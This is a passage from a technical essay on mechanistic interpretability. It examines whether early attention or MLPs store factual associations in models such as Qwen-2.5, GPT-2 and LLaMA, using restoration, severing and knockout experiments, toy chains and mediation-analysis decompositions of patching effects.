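Choe and colleagues' second kind of evidence comes from knockout. They zeroed the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token in a window of five consecutive layers, half as wide as Geva and colleagues' window, and moved it up through the model from layer 0.

They scored each run by the percentage of the damaged model's top 50 output tokens that match a word from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. They call this the objects rate, a variant of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate.

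Geva and colleagues required the same word, but Choe and colleagues accepted a similar meaning because larger models often produce a suitable word that differs from the one in Wikipedia. They converted words to vectors with Sentence-BERT, a model trained to place similar texts close together, and counted a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary for pairs close to it, since "combat" and "fight" pass at 0.71 while "movie" and "cinema" fail at 0.68.

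Knocking out early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B lowered the objects rate substantially. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek counterpart, knocking out early attention lowered it substantially as well. Choe and colleagues consider knockout a more reliable measure of attention's contribution than severing, and infer that Qwen stores a substantial portion of its factual associations in early attention. They therefore advise people editing facts in Qwen to target attention more than the MLPs.

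The knockout result is good evidence that Qwen depends on early attention at the end of the name. It is much weaker evidence that severing did not work as intended, because the two experiments also use different background runs, replacements for a module's output, and scoring methods.

Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Scoring the knockout by the probability of the answer would have made the two experiments more comparable, since the objects rate can fall while the right answer stays ranked first.

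The inference to storage is weaker still, since removing attention that only supplied the name could lower the objects rate just as much.

### Models that do not fit

Choe and colleagues present the difference as one between families, but several models cross the line.

A strong early attention effect is not unique to Qwen. GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, showed a significant restoration effect in early attention, although the smaller and larger GPT-2 models did not. It is the only exception named among the GPT models. The sample also included GPT-J, in which Meng and colleagues had found a strong early attention effect, so the two descriptions of GPT-J do not quite agree. This may be because the studies used different facts and different numbers of them.

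In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoring attention at the last subject token had no clear effect, but knocking out early attention clearly lowered the objects rate. Choe and colleagues conclude, against the restoration evidence, that this model recalls facts mainly in early attention. They had used knockout in Qwen to confirm the restoration result over the severing result, but the conflict between knockout and restoration in LLaMA-3.2-3B means that knockout cannot serve as a simple check on restoration. The conflict may arise only because a module can be necessary in a clean run without being sufficient to repair a corrupted one. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, knocking out early MLPs caused a large drop, which is the more familiar result.

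The DeepSeek distillations of Qwen also gave less uniform results under knockout than under restoration. The 14-billion-parameter version depended on both early attention and early MLPs. The 7-billion-parameter version gave inconsistent results, which Choe and colleagues leave for later work. They claim a central role for early attention in most, but not all, of the original Qwen models.

Depth doesn't explain the pattern. Choe and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion that models with few layers might store facts in early attention. But GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and GPT-2 Medium has 24, and neither showed a clear attention effect at the last subject token. LLaMA-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B both have 28 layers, yet restoration gave opposite results for them.

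### Single-token names and architecture

To test whether attention's early effect comes only from combining a subject's tokens, Choe and colleagues ran their four main models on 100 prompts about single-token subjects, where there is nothing to combine. They paraphrased the prompts until every model gave the same predictions. Restoration effects were still mainly in the early MLPs for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its DeepSeek counterpart still had stronger early attention effects than the GPT models.

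The control with single-token names is the best evidence against chunking, the joining of tokens, as a full explanation, at least in Qwen. Choe and colleagues also call the reliance on early attention an intrinsic property of the model. But attention at a single-token name can still read that token, and if the name opens the prompt, it can read nothing else. The attention output then depends entirely on the name, so restoring it puts clean information about the name back into the corrupted run. The control rules out chunking as the sole cause, but attention may still pass on the name.

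The single-token prompts also increased the restoration effect in all four models at the first token after the subject, where the words for the relation begin. Choe and colleagues suggest that a one-token name gives the model too few positions to accumulate information, so some of it accumulates at the next token instead.

They then compared the design of seven models to see what might separate Qwen from the rest:

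- The MLPs in the Qwen-based models have 8,960 or 13,824 hidden units. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B have fewer than either, with 6,400 and 8,192, but LLaMA-3.1-8B has 14,336 and still shows the MLP pattern.
- Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 336 attention heads in total, far fewer than the 1,200 of GPT-2 XL. Qwen-2.5-14B has 1,920 and shows the same attention pattern as its smaller relative.
- Qwen and LLaMA both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values to save memory. GPT-2 XL uses ordinary multi-head attention, but its restoration results resemble LLaMA's.
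- All seven split text with the same general method. Qwen's vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens is the largest, though LLaMA's 128,256 is much closer to it than to the 50,257 of GPT-2 XL.

No single factor accounted for the results, and Choe and colleagues suspect a combination of design and training. A comparison of seven models from three families was unlikely to identify a cause, because models in one family share many features besides the five compared, including most of their training data. A difference between families could therefore have many explanations.

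*Architecture, Not Scale*, a comparison of Qwen2.5 with the Pythia models, reports that models with grouped-query attention have more concentrated circuits (sets of components that together perform a task) than models with multi-head attention, including for factual recall. This could explain why attention's effect in Qwen comes from so few layers, but not why the effect is in attention at all, because LLaMA has grouped-query attention too. The paper also reports that recall circuits in Qwen2.5 abruptly collapse to a single bottleneck above a certain model size, so results from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen may not apply to the larger ones.

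### Later tests on Qwen and other families

A separate study supports the restoration half of the finding. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) restored modules in Qwen2.5-7B over 1,000 prompts, ten times as many as Choe and colleagues used. Restoring attention had its strongest effect in roughly the first five layers, at the middle and last tokens of the subject, and the effect fell sharply after that. Restoring the MLPs had its strongest effect in the middle layers, mostly at the last subject token. Liu and colleagues conclude that both modules store facts, but they report no severing test that could have challenged the attention result.

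They did check the result with a second measure. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. For the right answer r and a common wrong answer r′, Liu and colleagues computed how much of the lost lead an intervention restores:

LD = [LD_patched(r, r′) − LD_corrupted(r, r′)] / [LD_clean(r, r′) − LD_corrupted(r, r′)]

In each run, LD(r, r′) is the logit of r minus the logit of r′. The early attention peak appeared in both this measure and the plain probability.

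The agreement is useful because probability can mislead on this point. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) found that measuring by probability overstated some tokens relative to others. When measured this way in EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter multilingual model, attention at the last subject token looked more important than the MLPs at the end of the prompt. The paper based its main conclusions on logits instead. The early attention effect in Qwen2.5-7B does not seem to be such an artefact.

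The balance between the two modules is less certain. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes restoration results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model. With windows of ten layers, the main early site was in the MLPs, and early attention contributed less. Dream, a diffusion model initialized from Qwen's weights, had the same two sites. These results contradict the claim that early attention matters more than the MLPs in Qwen-based models, but they fit the milder claim in Choe and colleagues' appendix that both contribute. The instruction tuning, the set of facts and the width of the window could each have shifted the balance.

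The same study knocked out MLPs in Dream, ten layers at a time at the last subject token, and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. The resulting ranking of layers had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from restoration. Knockout and restoration can therefore agree closely about a relative of Qwen when the module, window and token are the same. The study did not run a matching knockout of attention, the module in dispute.

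Not every model outside these families has an early site. Fierro and colleagues found an early MLP site at the last subject token in EuroLLM, as in GPT-2 XL. In the 7.5-billion-parameter XGLM, which is multilingual like EuroLLM, they found no early site in the MLPs or in attention. A theory that explains only why some models favour early attention and others early MLPs would not explain the XGLM result.

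Qwen may also differ from other model families on tasks besides recall. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026), a study of number comparison, Qwen models relied on a small set of attention heads to write the relevant signal, while in other families the signal emerged much earlier and came from many components. This offers only indirect support because the task is different, but it makes it less likely that a quirk of the CounterFact prompts explains Qwen's attention effects.

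There is little evidence for newer models. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a 30-billion-parameter model from the generation after Qwen-2.5. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Instead of one MLP, each layer has 128 small networks called experts and sends each token to eight of them. Lu and colleagues added noise to the subject and restored the experts' combined output at the last token of the prompt. Restoring it at layer 44 of 48 had the strongest effect, both in the 128 cases they used to choose a layer and in 128 further cases.

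A single expert in that layer supplied 51.4 per cent of the average gain, although restoring it never brought the right answer to first place. In Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model, the expert that Lu and colleagues picked had less effect than the others active in its layer, and only the pair that the router had selected together stood out. Neither test bears on the disagreement over Qwen-2.5, because they did not restore attention and did all their restoring at the end of the prompt, rather than in the early layers at the subject's name.

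## A module can supply the subject's name without holding the fact

Restoration and severing can disagree even when both work as intended and no module can replace another. This can happen in a model with only two working modules, one feeding the other.

### A chain of two modules

Take the last subject token, "le", and let x be 1 when the name is intact and 0 when noise obscures it. An early attention module writes the subject's identity, an MLP turns the identity into the fact, and the output reads the fact:

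a = x

m = a

y = m

A later attention module at the same token writes nothing useful in either run. The values a, m and y are all 1 in the clean run and all 0 in the corrupted run. In the table, frozen modules keep their values from the corrupted run.

| Intervention | a | m | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run, restore the early attention output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run, restore the MLP output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
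| Corrupted run, restore the state after early attention | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, with the MLP frozen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with later attention frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, knock out early attention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean run, knock out the MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Attention doesn't hold the fact, but restoring early attention recovers the whole answer because the MLP needs only the subject's identity to produce it. Under severing, the gap is 1 for the MLP and 0 for both early and late attention.

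In this chain attention and the MLP have equal restoration effects, whereas in Qwen-2.5-1.5B the effect of early attention was the larger. A small change reproduces that too. Suppose that four MLPs each supply a quarter of the fact:

y = (m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4) / 4, with every m_j = a

Restoring attention still has an effect of 1, while restoring any one of the four MLPs has an effect of 0.25. Freezing all four MLPs removes the entire effect. Attention now has the largest restoration effect of any single module, even though the MLPs hold the entire fact.

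This derivation explains how the Qwen pattern could arise. Whether it did so this way depends on what early attention writes in a trained model.

### How early layers assemble a name

Detokenization is the joining of tokens into a word or name. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the model received as the tokens "Libert" and "arian".

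*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on how attention and MLPs divide this work. Busigin and Pinter split English words that are normally one token in Llama-2-7B into two, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". The target was the model's own late-layer vector for the unsplit word. They then paired a split that the model combined well with one it combined badly, and copied module outputs at the last token from the good run into the bad one.

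In 6,409 of the pairs, the two words had the same second token, as in "po|or" and "err|or". An MLP at that token starts from the same embedding in both runs, so only attention can bring in the difference. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (counting from zero) closed 53 per cent of the gap between the runs. In another 6,254 pairs, the words had the same first token, as in "fo|lder" and "fo|od". For these, copying the attention output closed 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53 per cent. Attention evidently passes on which token came first, and the MLP combines this with the second token.

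Attention in that layer also moves information between ordinary words, but this matters much less than it does for split words. When Busigin and Pinter repeated the intervention on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on the same measure.

The timing agrees with an earlier study of Llama-2-7B, *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024), which measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. The last token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and the attention weight then fell by up to about 90 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the copying experiment because attention weights alone do not establish an effect on the output.

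Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether a model can still recall a fact when it fails to assemble the subject's name. They split the names of countries in two and asked the model for their capitals. The model answered 95 per cent correctly with the names intact and 88 per cent with the names split. They then removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name at the last name token, which occurred in only about 5 per cent of layers. Accuracy fell to 41 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when they removed the same number of randomly chosen MLP outputs.

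The MLP outputs in this experiment carried the country's name, and removing them still made the model get many of the capitals wrong. A large gap under severing is therefore ambiguous in the same way as a large restoration effect for attention. The frozen MLPs may hold the fact, or they may identify the subject for later modules that hold it.

Once the model has assembled a name, it seems to discard information about the individual tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers to recover nearby tokens from a hidden state. On 5,063 CounterFact prompts that Llama-2-7B answered correctly, the classifiers became much less accurate in the early layers at the last subject token, both for the preceding tokens and for the token at that position. Other positions did not show this drop. A vector for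 "Star Wars" seems to replace the separate traces of "Star" and "Wars", though the tokens may survive in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. The experiment also does not show which modules cause the change.

### Why assembly may look different in different models

Busigin and Pinter found the same division between attention and MLPs in twelve models from eight families, none of them Qwen. The process took few layers in models with rotary position encoding, which makes the distance between two tokens directly available to attention. It took more layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position in the prompt.

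For words split into three tokens, they copied the whole state at the last token and looked for the first layer where this closed at least 80 per cent of the gap. That was layer 2 in GPT-J and layer 14 in GPT-2 XL. The difference may help explain why Meng and colleagues saw a strong early attention effect in GPT-J but little in GPT-2 XL, because their ten-layer windows would cover all of the assembly in GPT-J but only part of it in GPT-2 XL.

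This cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-2 Large needed 13 layers on the same test, yet it had a strong early attention effect in Choe and colleagues' restoration experiments. Qwen and LLaMA both use rotary encoding, so rotary encoding does not explain why restoration gives different results for them. The experiments also used common words that were split artificially, and Busigin and Pinter leave open whether names that always have several tokens follow the same process.

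### From the name to the fact

In *Fact Finding*, a series of Google DeepMind posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) traced how Pythia 2.8B gets from an athlete's name to the sport they play. They gave the model the names of 1,500 athletes and asked which of three sports each one played. The surname alone is rarely enough, so the model has to combine the tokens of the name before it can look up the sport.

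The researchers replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages while the model processed the name, and accuracy fell only slightly. In the remaining computation, layers 0 and 1 gathered the name at its last token, and the MLPs of layers 2 to 6 turned it into a vector that represented the sport. With the rest of the prompt also removed, a linear classifier could still read the sport from that vector with 85 per cent accuracy. Before those MLPs, the sport could be read only poorly this way.

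For athletes with two-token names, the Google DeepMind team simplified the gathering step further by replacing it with the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname. This reduced accuracy modestly. Adding the two vectors cannot look up a fact that depends on the combination of names, so the MLPs had to do the lookup.

The trained model works like the toy chain, gathering the name and looking up the fact in separate steps. However, this result covers one narrow task, and the team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. They acknowledge that this filter probably let in some lucky guesses.

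In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for single MLP neurons that responded strongly and consistently to a given person or place. For 99 per cent of 200 well-known entities, the best candidate was in layers 0 to 5. Reversing the sign of the Barack Obama neuron and tripling its strength lowered a normalised score for recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The suppression test succeeded for 131 of the 200 neurons.

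Yona and colleagues also tried to supply an entity that the prompt did not mention. They put an "X" where the name should be, gave it the average vector for entities, and activated one neuron for the missing entity. The model then had a correct answer among its top five tokens for 63.3 per cent of 109 questions, all of which it could answer when the name was present. When they activated a neuron for the wrong entity, the figure was 1.8 per cent. The 63.3 per cent somewhat overstates the effect, because they chose the activation strength separately for each entity.

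The same neuron often responded to misspellings, acronyms and translations of a name, so it probably identifies the subject, while later modules probably supply most of the facts. These results place an important MLP step in Qwen's early layers, where restoration also shows the attention effect. But they don't show what attention contributes to that step, and the effects were weaker in the other model families tested.

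Gathering a name and looking up its attributes may not be clearly separate steps in every model. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) knocks out one attention or MLP block at a time and measures the change in the final vector for an entity. Only blocks in the first layer had an effect, and the paper concludes that there is no clear location where the model completes an entity's representation. But removing single blocks could easily miss a lookup that several MLPs share, as in the chain with four MLPs.

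### Attention as a store of attributes

On the rival account, early attention in Qwen writes attributes of the subject itself. Nothing in the architecture rules this out. An attention head multiplies the vector it reads by a value matrix and then by an output matrix. Suppose that k_n is the vector for subject n, v_n is the vector for its attribute, and the subject vectors are at right angles to one another and have length 1. The two matrices can then combine into a lookup table:

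W = Σ_n v_n k_nᵀ

W k_j = v_j

A matrix could return the vector for Seattle when given the vector for the Space Needle, with no MLP involved. Such a matrix is called an associative memory. Nichani and colleagues treat the weights of both attention and MLPs as associative memories, which explains how their single-layer transformer can store facts in either.

MLPs can store more complicated associations. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an MLP with three hidden units for every possible pair of subject and attribute. Given any two of a subject, its relation and its attribute, the MLP returns the third. Its input is the sum of the two known vectors, so something else must first bring them together at one position.

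Training does not guarantee that a transformer will divide the work this way. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tested whether a transformer would use an MLP built to hold the facts or would memorise them in its attention weights. The transformer used the MLP with over 99 per cent accuracy after four changes to its design. One change fixed attention's value and output matrices to the identity matrix, so that attention could move vectors but could not turn a subject into its attribute. The four changes together were sufficient, but the result does not show that each was necessary.

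In large trained models, most of the evidence that attention stores facts concerns later heads. The Google DeepMind team built a classifier for the three sports directly from the weights of one head in layer 16 of Pythia and the model's output weights, and it reached 98 per cent accuracy. But the sport was already readable by layer 6, so this head translates an attribute supplied by the MLPs into an output word. Geva and colleagues found links between subjects and attributes in some heads, which are better candidates for storage. Those heads deliver the answer at the end of the prompt, however, whereas the dispute over Qwen concerns early attention at the subject's name.

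Severing provides evidence against the simplest version of the rival account, in which attention writes the finished fact and the output reads it directly. If that were true, the toy model would reduce to y = a, and freezing the MLPs after restoring the state would not reduce the effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Choe and colleagues found that severing the MLPs removed more than four-fifths of the AIE. Early attention could still write part of the fact, for example that the Space Needle is somewhere in Washington state, with the MLPs then narrowing this down to Seattle.

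A model may also use both routes. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models recall a fact by adding up several independent mechanisms that each contribute to the right answer. Early attention might therefore both supply the name to the MLPs and write an attribute of its own.

### What the single-token control can tell us

Both accounts are compatible with the single-token control of Choe and colleagues, who do not say where the subjects stood in the prompts. If "France" opens the prompt, with no special marker before it, attention there must give that token a weight of 1. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, the attention output is:

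a_1(l) = Σ_n O_n V_n h_1(l−1)

V_n and O_n are the value and output matrices of head n. The module is now a fixed linear map of a single vector. This map might copy the name into another part of the residual stream, or it might be the lookup table W, which returns an attribute of France. If the later MLPs can use the copy, restoring the module would have the same effect in both cases.

When the subject comes later in the prompt, as in "The capital of France is", attention at "France" can also read "The capital of". These words come before the noise, so their vectors are identical in the clean and corrupted runs. Any difference in the attention output therefore still originates in the name, either because attention reads the name or because the name affects how much weight attention gives each earlier word.

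A clean copy of the name could bring back the answer in the corrupted run, where the embedding of "France" is still noisy, even if the answer would not depend on that copy in an intact run. Choe and colleagues report only restoration results for these prompts, so we do not know whether Qwen needs early attention to recall facts about single-token subjects.

Single-token subjects would allow a fairer severing test of attention. Restoring the embedding of the only noisy token makes the whole prompt clean, so attention receives its normal input. Freezing attention at that token would then measure how much the answer depends on attention there, from the first layer onwards. A large gap between the runs with and without freezing would show that attention matters, but attention could still be passing on the subject's name rather than the fact.

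### Restoring attention while the MLPs stay frozen

To separate the two accounts, an experimenter can combine restoration with freezing:

1. Save the activations of the clean run and the corrupted run.
2. Repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, restore the early attention outputs at the last subject token, and measure the gain in the probability of the right answer.
3. Do the same again, but freeze every MLP at that token at its corrupted output.
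4. Divide the gain in step 3 by the gain in step 2.

In symbols, where a_i covers the chosen early layers and m_i covers all layers:

survival = (P*[o; a_i clean, m_i frozen] − P*[o]) / (P*[o; a_i clean] − P*[o])

If attention only supplies the subject's name to the MLPs at that token, the fraction of the effect of restoring attention that remains when those MLPs are frozen should be close to 0. If attention writes the finished fact, the fraction should be close to 1. For example, if restoring attention raises the probability of "Seattle" by 0.40, but by only 0.02 with the MLPs frozen, the fraction is 0.05. The severing experiment of Choe and colleagues is similar, but it restores a whole hidden state instead of attention outputs alone.

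A surviving effect would support storage in attention only after two further checks. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attention's effect was most concentrated in the fourth layer. Earlier MLPs have already processed the subject by then, so a clean attention output from that layer may carry an attribute that one of them retrieved. The experimenter could avoid this by restoring attention only in layer 0, where it runs before any MLP, or by saving the attention outputs from a clean run with the MLPs disabled at the subject tokens.

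MLPs at later tokens could also look up the fact, since attention could move the subject's name to the next word, where the MLPs are not frozen. This is realistic because restoration had a stronger effect at the next word when the subjects were single tokens. Freezing the MLPs there as well would test for it.

If the effect disappears, attention might still have written an attribute, but in a form that only an MLP can make usable. A classifier trained to read the attribute from the attention output could detect this. Misleading output from the frozen MLPs could also hide a real contribution from attention, as in ordinary severing.

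As they describe it, Farahani and Johansson's severing has much the same form. But ATLAS can draw on retrieved documents as well as its weights, so their results do not establish what early attention writes in Qwen.

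## Why restoring and corrupting the same module can give unequal effects

In the chain of two modules, restoring a module and corrupting it have equal effects. In trained models the two effects often differ, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. The difference has an exact definition, and measuring it takes four runs of the model.

### The four runs

Write a for the intact prompt and a′ for the corrupted one (this a has nothing to do with the attention output a_i). M is the module under study, M(a) is its output on the intact prompt, and Y is the quantity the experimenter measures, such as the probability of "Seattle". The experimenter can set the prompt and the module's output separately, which gives four combinations:

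| | Module's output clean | Module's output corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Rest of the model clean** | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) |
| **Rest of the model corrupted** | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) |

"The rest of the model" here means everything that reaches the answer without passing through M. In all four runs, later modules respond to whatever input they receive.

Noising compares the two cells of the top row, and restoration compares those of the bottom row:

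noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

restoration effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

INT is zero if the module's output makes the same difference whether the rest of the model is clean or corrupted. INT is positive if the output matters more when the rest is clean, and negative if it matters more when the rest is corrupted.

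Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. Restoring the module raises it from 0.10 to 0.30, so the restoration effect is 0.20. Corrupting the module lowers it from 0.90 to 0.40, so the noising effect is 0.50. INT is 0.30.

Cleaning everything except the module would raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, a direct effect of 0.30. The total effect then has three parts:

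total effect = restoration effect + direct effect + INT

0.80 = 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30

The remaining 0.30 appears only when the module and the rest of the model are both clean, so neither accounts for it alone. Restoring the module leaves this 0.30 out of its measured effect, while corrupting the module includes all of it.

### The same term in mediation analysis

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they try to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial cannot do this without special assumptions. For example, a doctor cannot withhold a treatment from a patient while setting the patient's aspirin intake to what the treatment would have caused. In a language model, researchers can test all four combinations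 of clean or corrupted input and clean or corrupted module state for every fact.

VanderWeele (2013) showed in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* that what researchers often take to be an indirect effect splits into a "pure" indirect effect and a mediated interaction. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes the mediated interaction with the same four terms as INT above.

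The term "natural indirect effect" is confusing because papers use it for different quantities. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined a "pure" direct effect and a "total" indirect effect, and Pearl kept their direct effect but renamed it "natural". In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001, the natural indirect effect is the restoration effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), the main study of interaction in transformers, follows VanderWeele and uses the same term for the noising effect.

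| Author | Name for the restoration effect | Name for the noising effect |
|---|---|---|
| Robins and Greenland | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect |
| Pearl | Natural indirect effect | Minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from a to a′ |
| VanderWeele | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Pure indirect effect | Natural indirect effect |

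*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses another label, "causal indirect effect", for the gain from inserting an attention head's average clean activation into a corrupted prompt. The average indirect effect (AIE) in studies of factual recall is usually a restoration effect, so VanderWeele would call it a pure indirect effect.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues write that interaction has been present in every activation patching study. This is too broad, since they prove in the same paper that restoration measures the pure effect, without the interaction. But restoration and noising each measure the module against one particular background, so even the pure effect isn't what the module contributes by itself. If one swapped the labels "clean" and "corrupted", noising would give the pure effect (with its sign reversed), and INT would stay the same.

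### AND and OR

The earlier example of two modules, in which the answer needs either both of them or only one, contains the extreme cases of interaction. Heimersheim and Nanda call them AND and OR circuits. With modules A and B, the AND circuit gives:

| AND | A clean | A corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **B clean** | 1 | 0 |
| **B corrupted** | 0 | 0 |

Noising A has an effect of 1, restoring A has an effect of 0, and INT is +1. The same holds for B by symmetry, so an experimenter who restores one module at a time would miss both.

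In an OR circuit, either module is enough:

| OR | A clean | A corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **B clean** | 1 | 1 |
| **B corrupted** | 1 | 0 |

Now noising A has an effect of 0, restoring it has an effect of 1, and INT is −1. An experimenter who corrupts one module at a time would miss both. (The paragraph on OR circuits in Heimersheim and Nanda's guide twice prints "denoising" where the sense requires "noising".)

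*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of AND from Pearl and Mackenzie. A drug activates a protein, and the two then act together against a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated protein has any effect alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug treats the disease.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an example closer to factual recall, an imaginary circuit that a model might use to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both embeddings as necessary. Restoring a single component works only for the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because the neuron also needs "Peace", which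 is still corrupted.

The Space Needle prompt has the same structure. Attention brings "Space" and "Need" to the position of "le", but the noise also corrupts the embedding of "le". If the MLPs there depend on all parts of the name, restoring attention alone will have little effect, while corrupting it in a clean run will do great damage. LLaMA-3.2-3B may be an example, since restoring its early attention had no clear effect but knocking it out did.

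Restoring Qwen's early attention has a strong effect, so its clean output must recover much of the answer despite the noisy embedding. One possible reason is that attention at "le" can also read "le" itself, and so write a clean copy of that token into the stream along with the others.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest corrupting "Nobel" and "Peace" separately to find out which component depends on which word. The equivalent here would be to add noise to "Space" and "Need" but not to "le". A clean attention output would then be combined with a clean embedding, and a module that had looked unimportant only because of the AND should show a restoration effect.

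They also cite serial dependence, such as a later head relying on an earlier one, as a real source of AND behaviour. But dependence alone doesn't produce it. In the chain of two modules, the MLP depends entirely on attention, yet INT is zero for both. AND behaviour appears when the later module also needs something else that the experimenter has left corrupted.

### How the choice of metric creates an interaction

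Two modules can simply add their contributions and still seem to interact, because of the scale on which the experimenter measures the answer. Let z be the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of its only competitor, so that the probability of "Seattle" is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A and B are 1 when the corresponding module is clean and 0 when it is corrupted. Each adds 4 to z whatever the other does. The two columns of the table differ only in the starting point:

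| State of the two modules | z = −2 + 4A + 4B | p | z = −6 + 4A + 4B | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both corrupted | −2 | 0.119 | −6 | 0.002 |
| One clean | 2 | 0.881 | −2 | 0.119 |
| Both clean | 6 | 0.998 | 2 | 0.881 |

When the starting point is −2, restoring A raises the probability by 0.762, while noising A lowers it by only 0.117. INT is −0.645, so the two modules look like OR. When the starting point is −6, the two effects swap sizes, INT is +0.645, and the same modules look like AND. In logits, all four effects are exactly 4, and INT is zero in both cases.

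The effects are unequal in probability because p is an S-shaped function of z, steep around p = 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1. If z started at −4, the two steps would lie symmetrically around p = 0.5, and the effects would be equal even in probability.

Real prompts can produce large distortions of this kind. In Hase and colleagues' version of the Space Needle prompt, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. If we use the log-odds to extend z to many competitors, z fell from about 2.5 to −6.9. Suppose that two modules each account for exactly half of that drop in z. Restoring one of them would raise the probability by 0.098, while corrupting one would lower it by 0.824. An experimenter could easily dismiss a module based on restoration and call the same module essential based on noising, even though the two modules don't interact.

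Using the log probability only partly solves this problem, because it follows the logit closely while the probability is small but flattens as the probability approaches 1. In the example that starts at −2, restoring A raises log p by 2.0 and noising A lowers it by 0.12.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the difference between two logits most, because a module's contribution to the residual stream adds to that difference almost linearly, apart from the final normalisation. But the corrupted model probably favours the wrong answer, so an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately may lower the wrong answer's logit and seem to help the right one. They also recommend checking the individual logits.

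Changing the scale can remove an interaction only in intermediate cases. In a complete AND or OR, three of the four cells are equal on any scale, so the interaction remains. If an interaction persists in logits, it comes from the model's computation, including the normalisation, and not from the conversion to probability.

### What determines its size in a transformer

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show why we should expect such interactions in a transformer. Their Proposition 3.1 applies the decomposition derived above to a single attention head or MLP. The residual stream carries information around every module. For an MLP, this bypass is the stream it read from. For an attention head, it is the incoming stream plus the outputs of the other heads in the layer. Patching the module leaves the bypass unchanged, and later layers then process the bypass and the module's patched output together.

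Their Proposition 3.2 relates the interaction to three quantities. Let δ_M be the change in the module's output between the corrupted and clean runs, and δ_B the change in the bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream at the point where M writes into the outcome Y, and h′ the value of that stream in the corrupted run. The four runs are then:

Y(a′) = Ψ(h′)

Y(a′, M(a)) = Ψ(h′ + δ_M)

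Y(a, M(a′)) = Ψ(h′ + δ_B)

Y(a) = Ψ(h′ + δ_M + δ_B)

The four values of the stream are the corners of a parallelogram. Restoration and noising both measure the change in Ψ over a step of δ_M, but restoration starts from h′ and noising starts from h′ + δ_B. The results differ only if the slope of Ψ along δ_M changes between those starting points. The second derivatives of Ψ, which form a matrix called the Hessian, describe how its slope changes. Averaging the Hessian over the parallelogram gives H̄, and:

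INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

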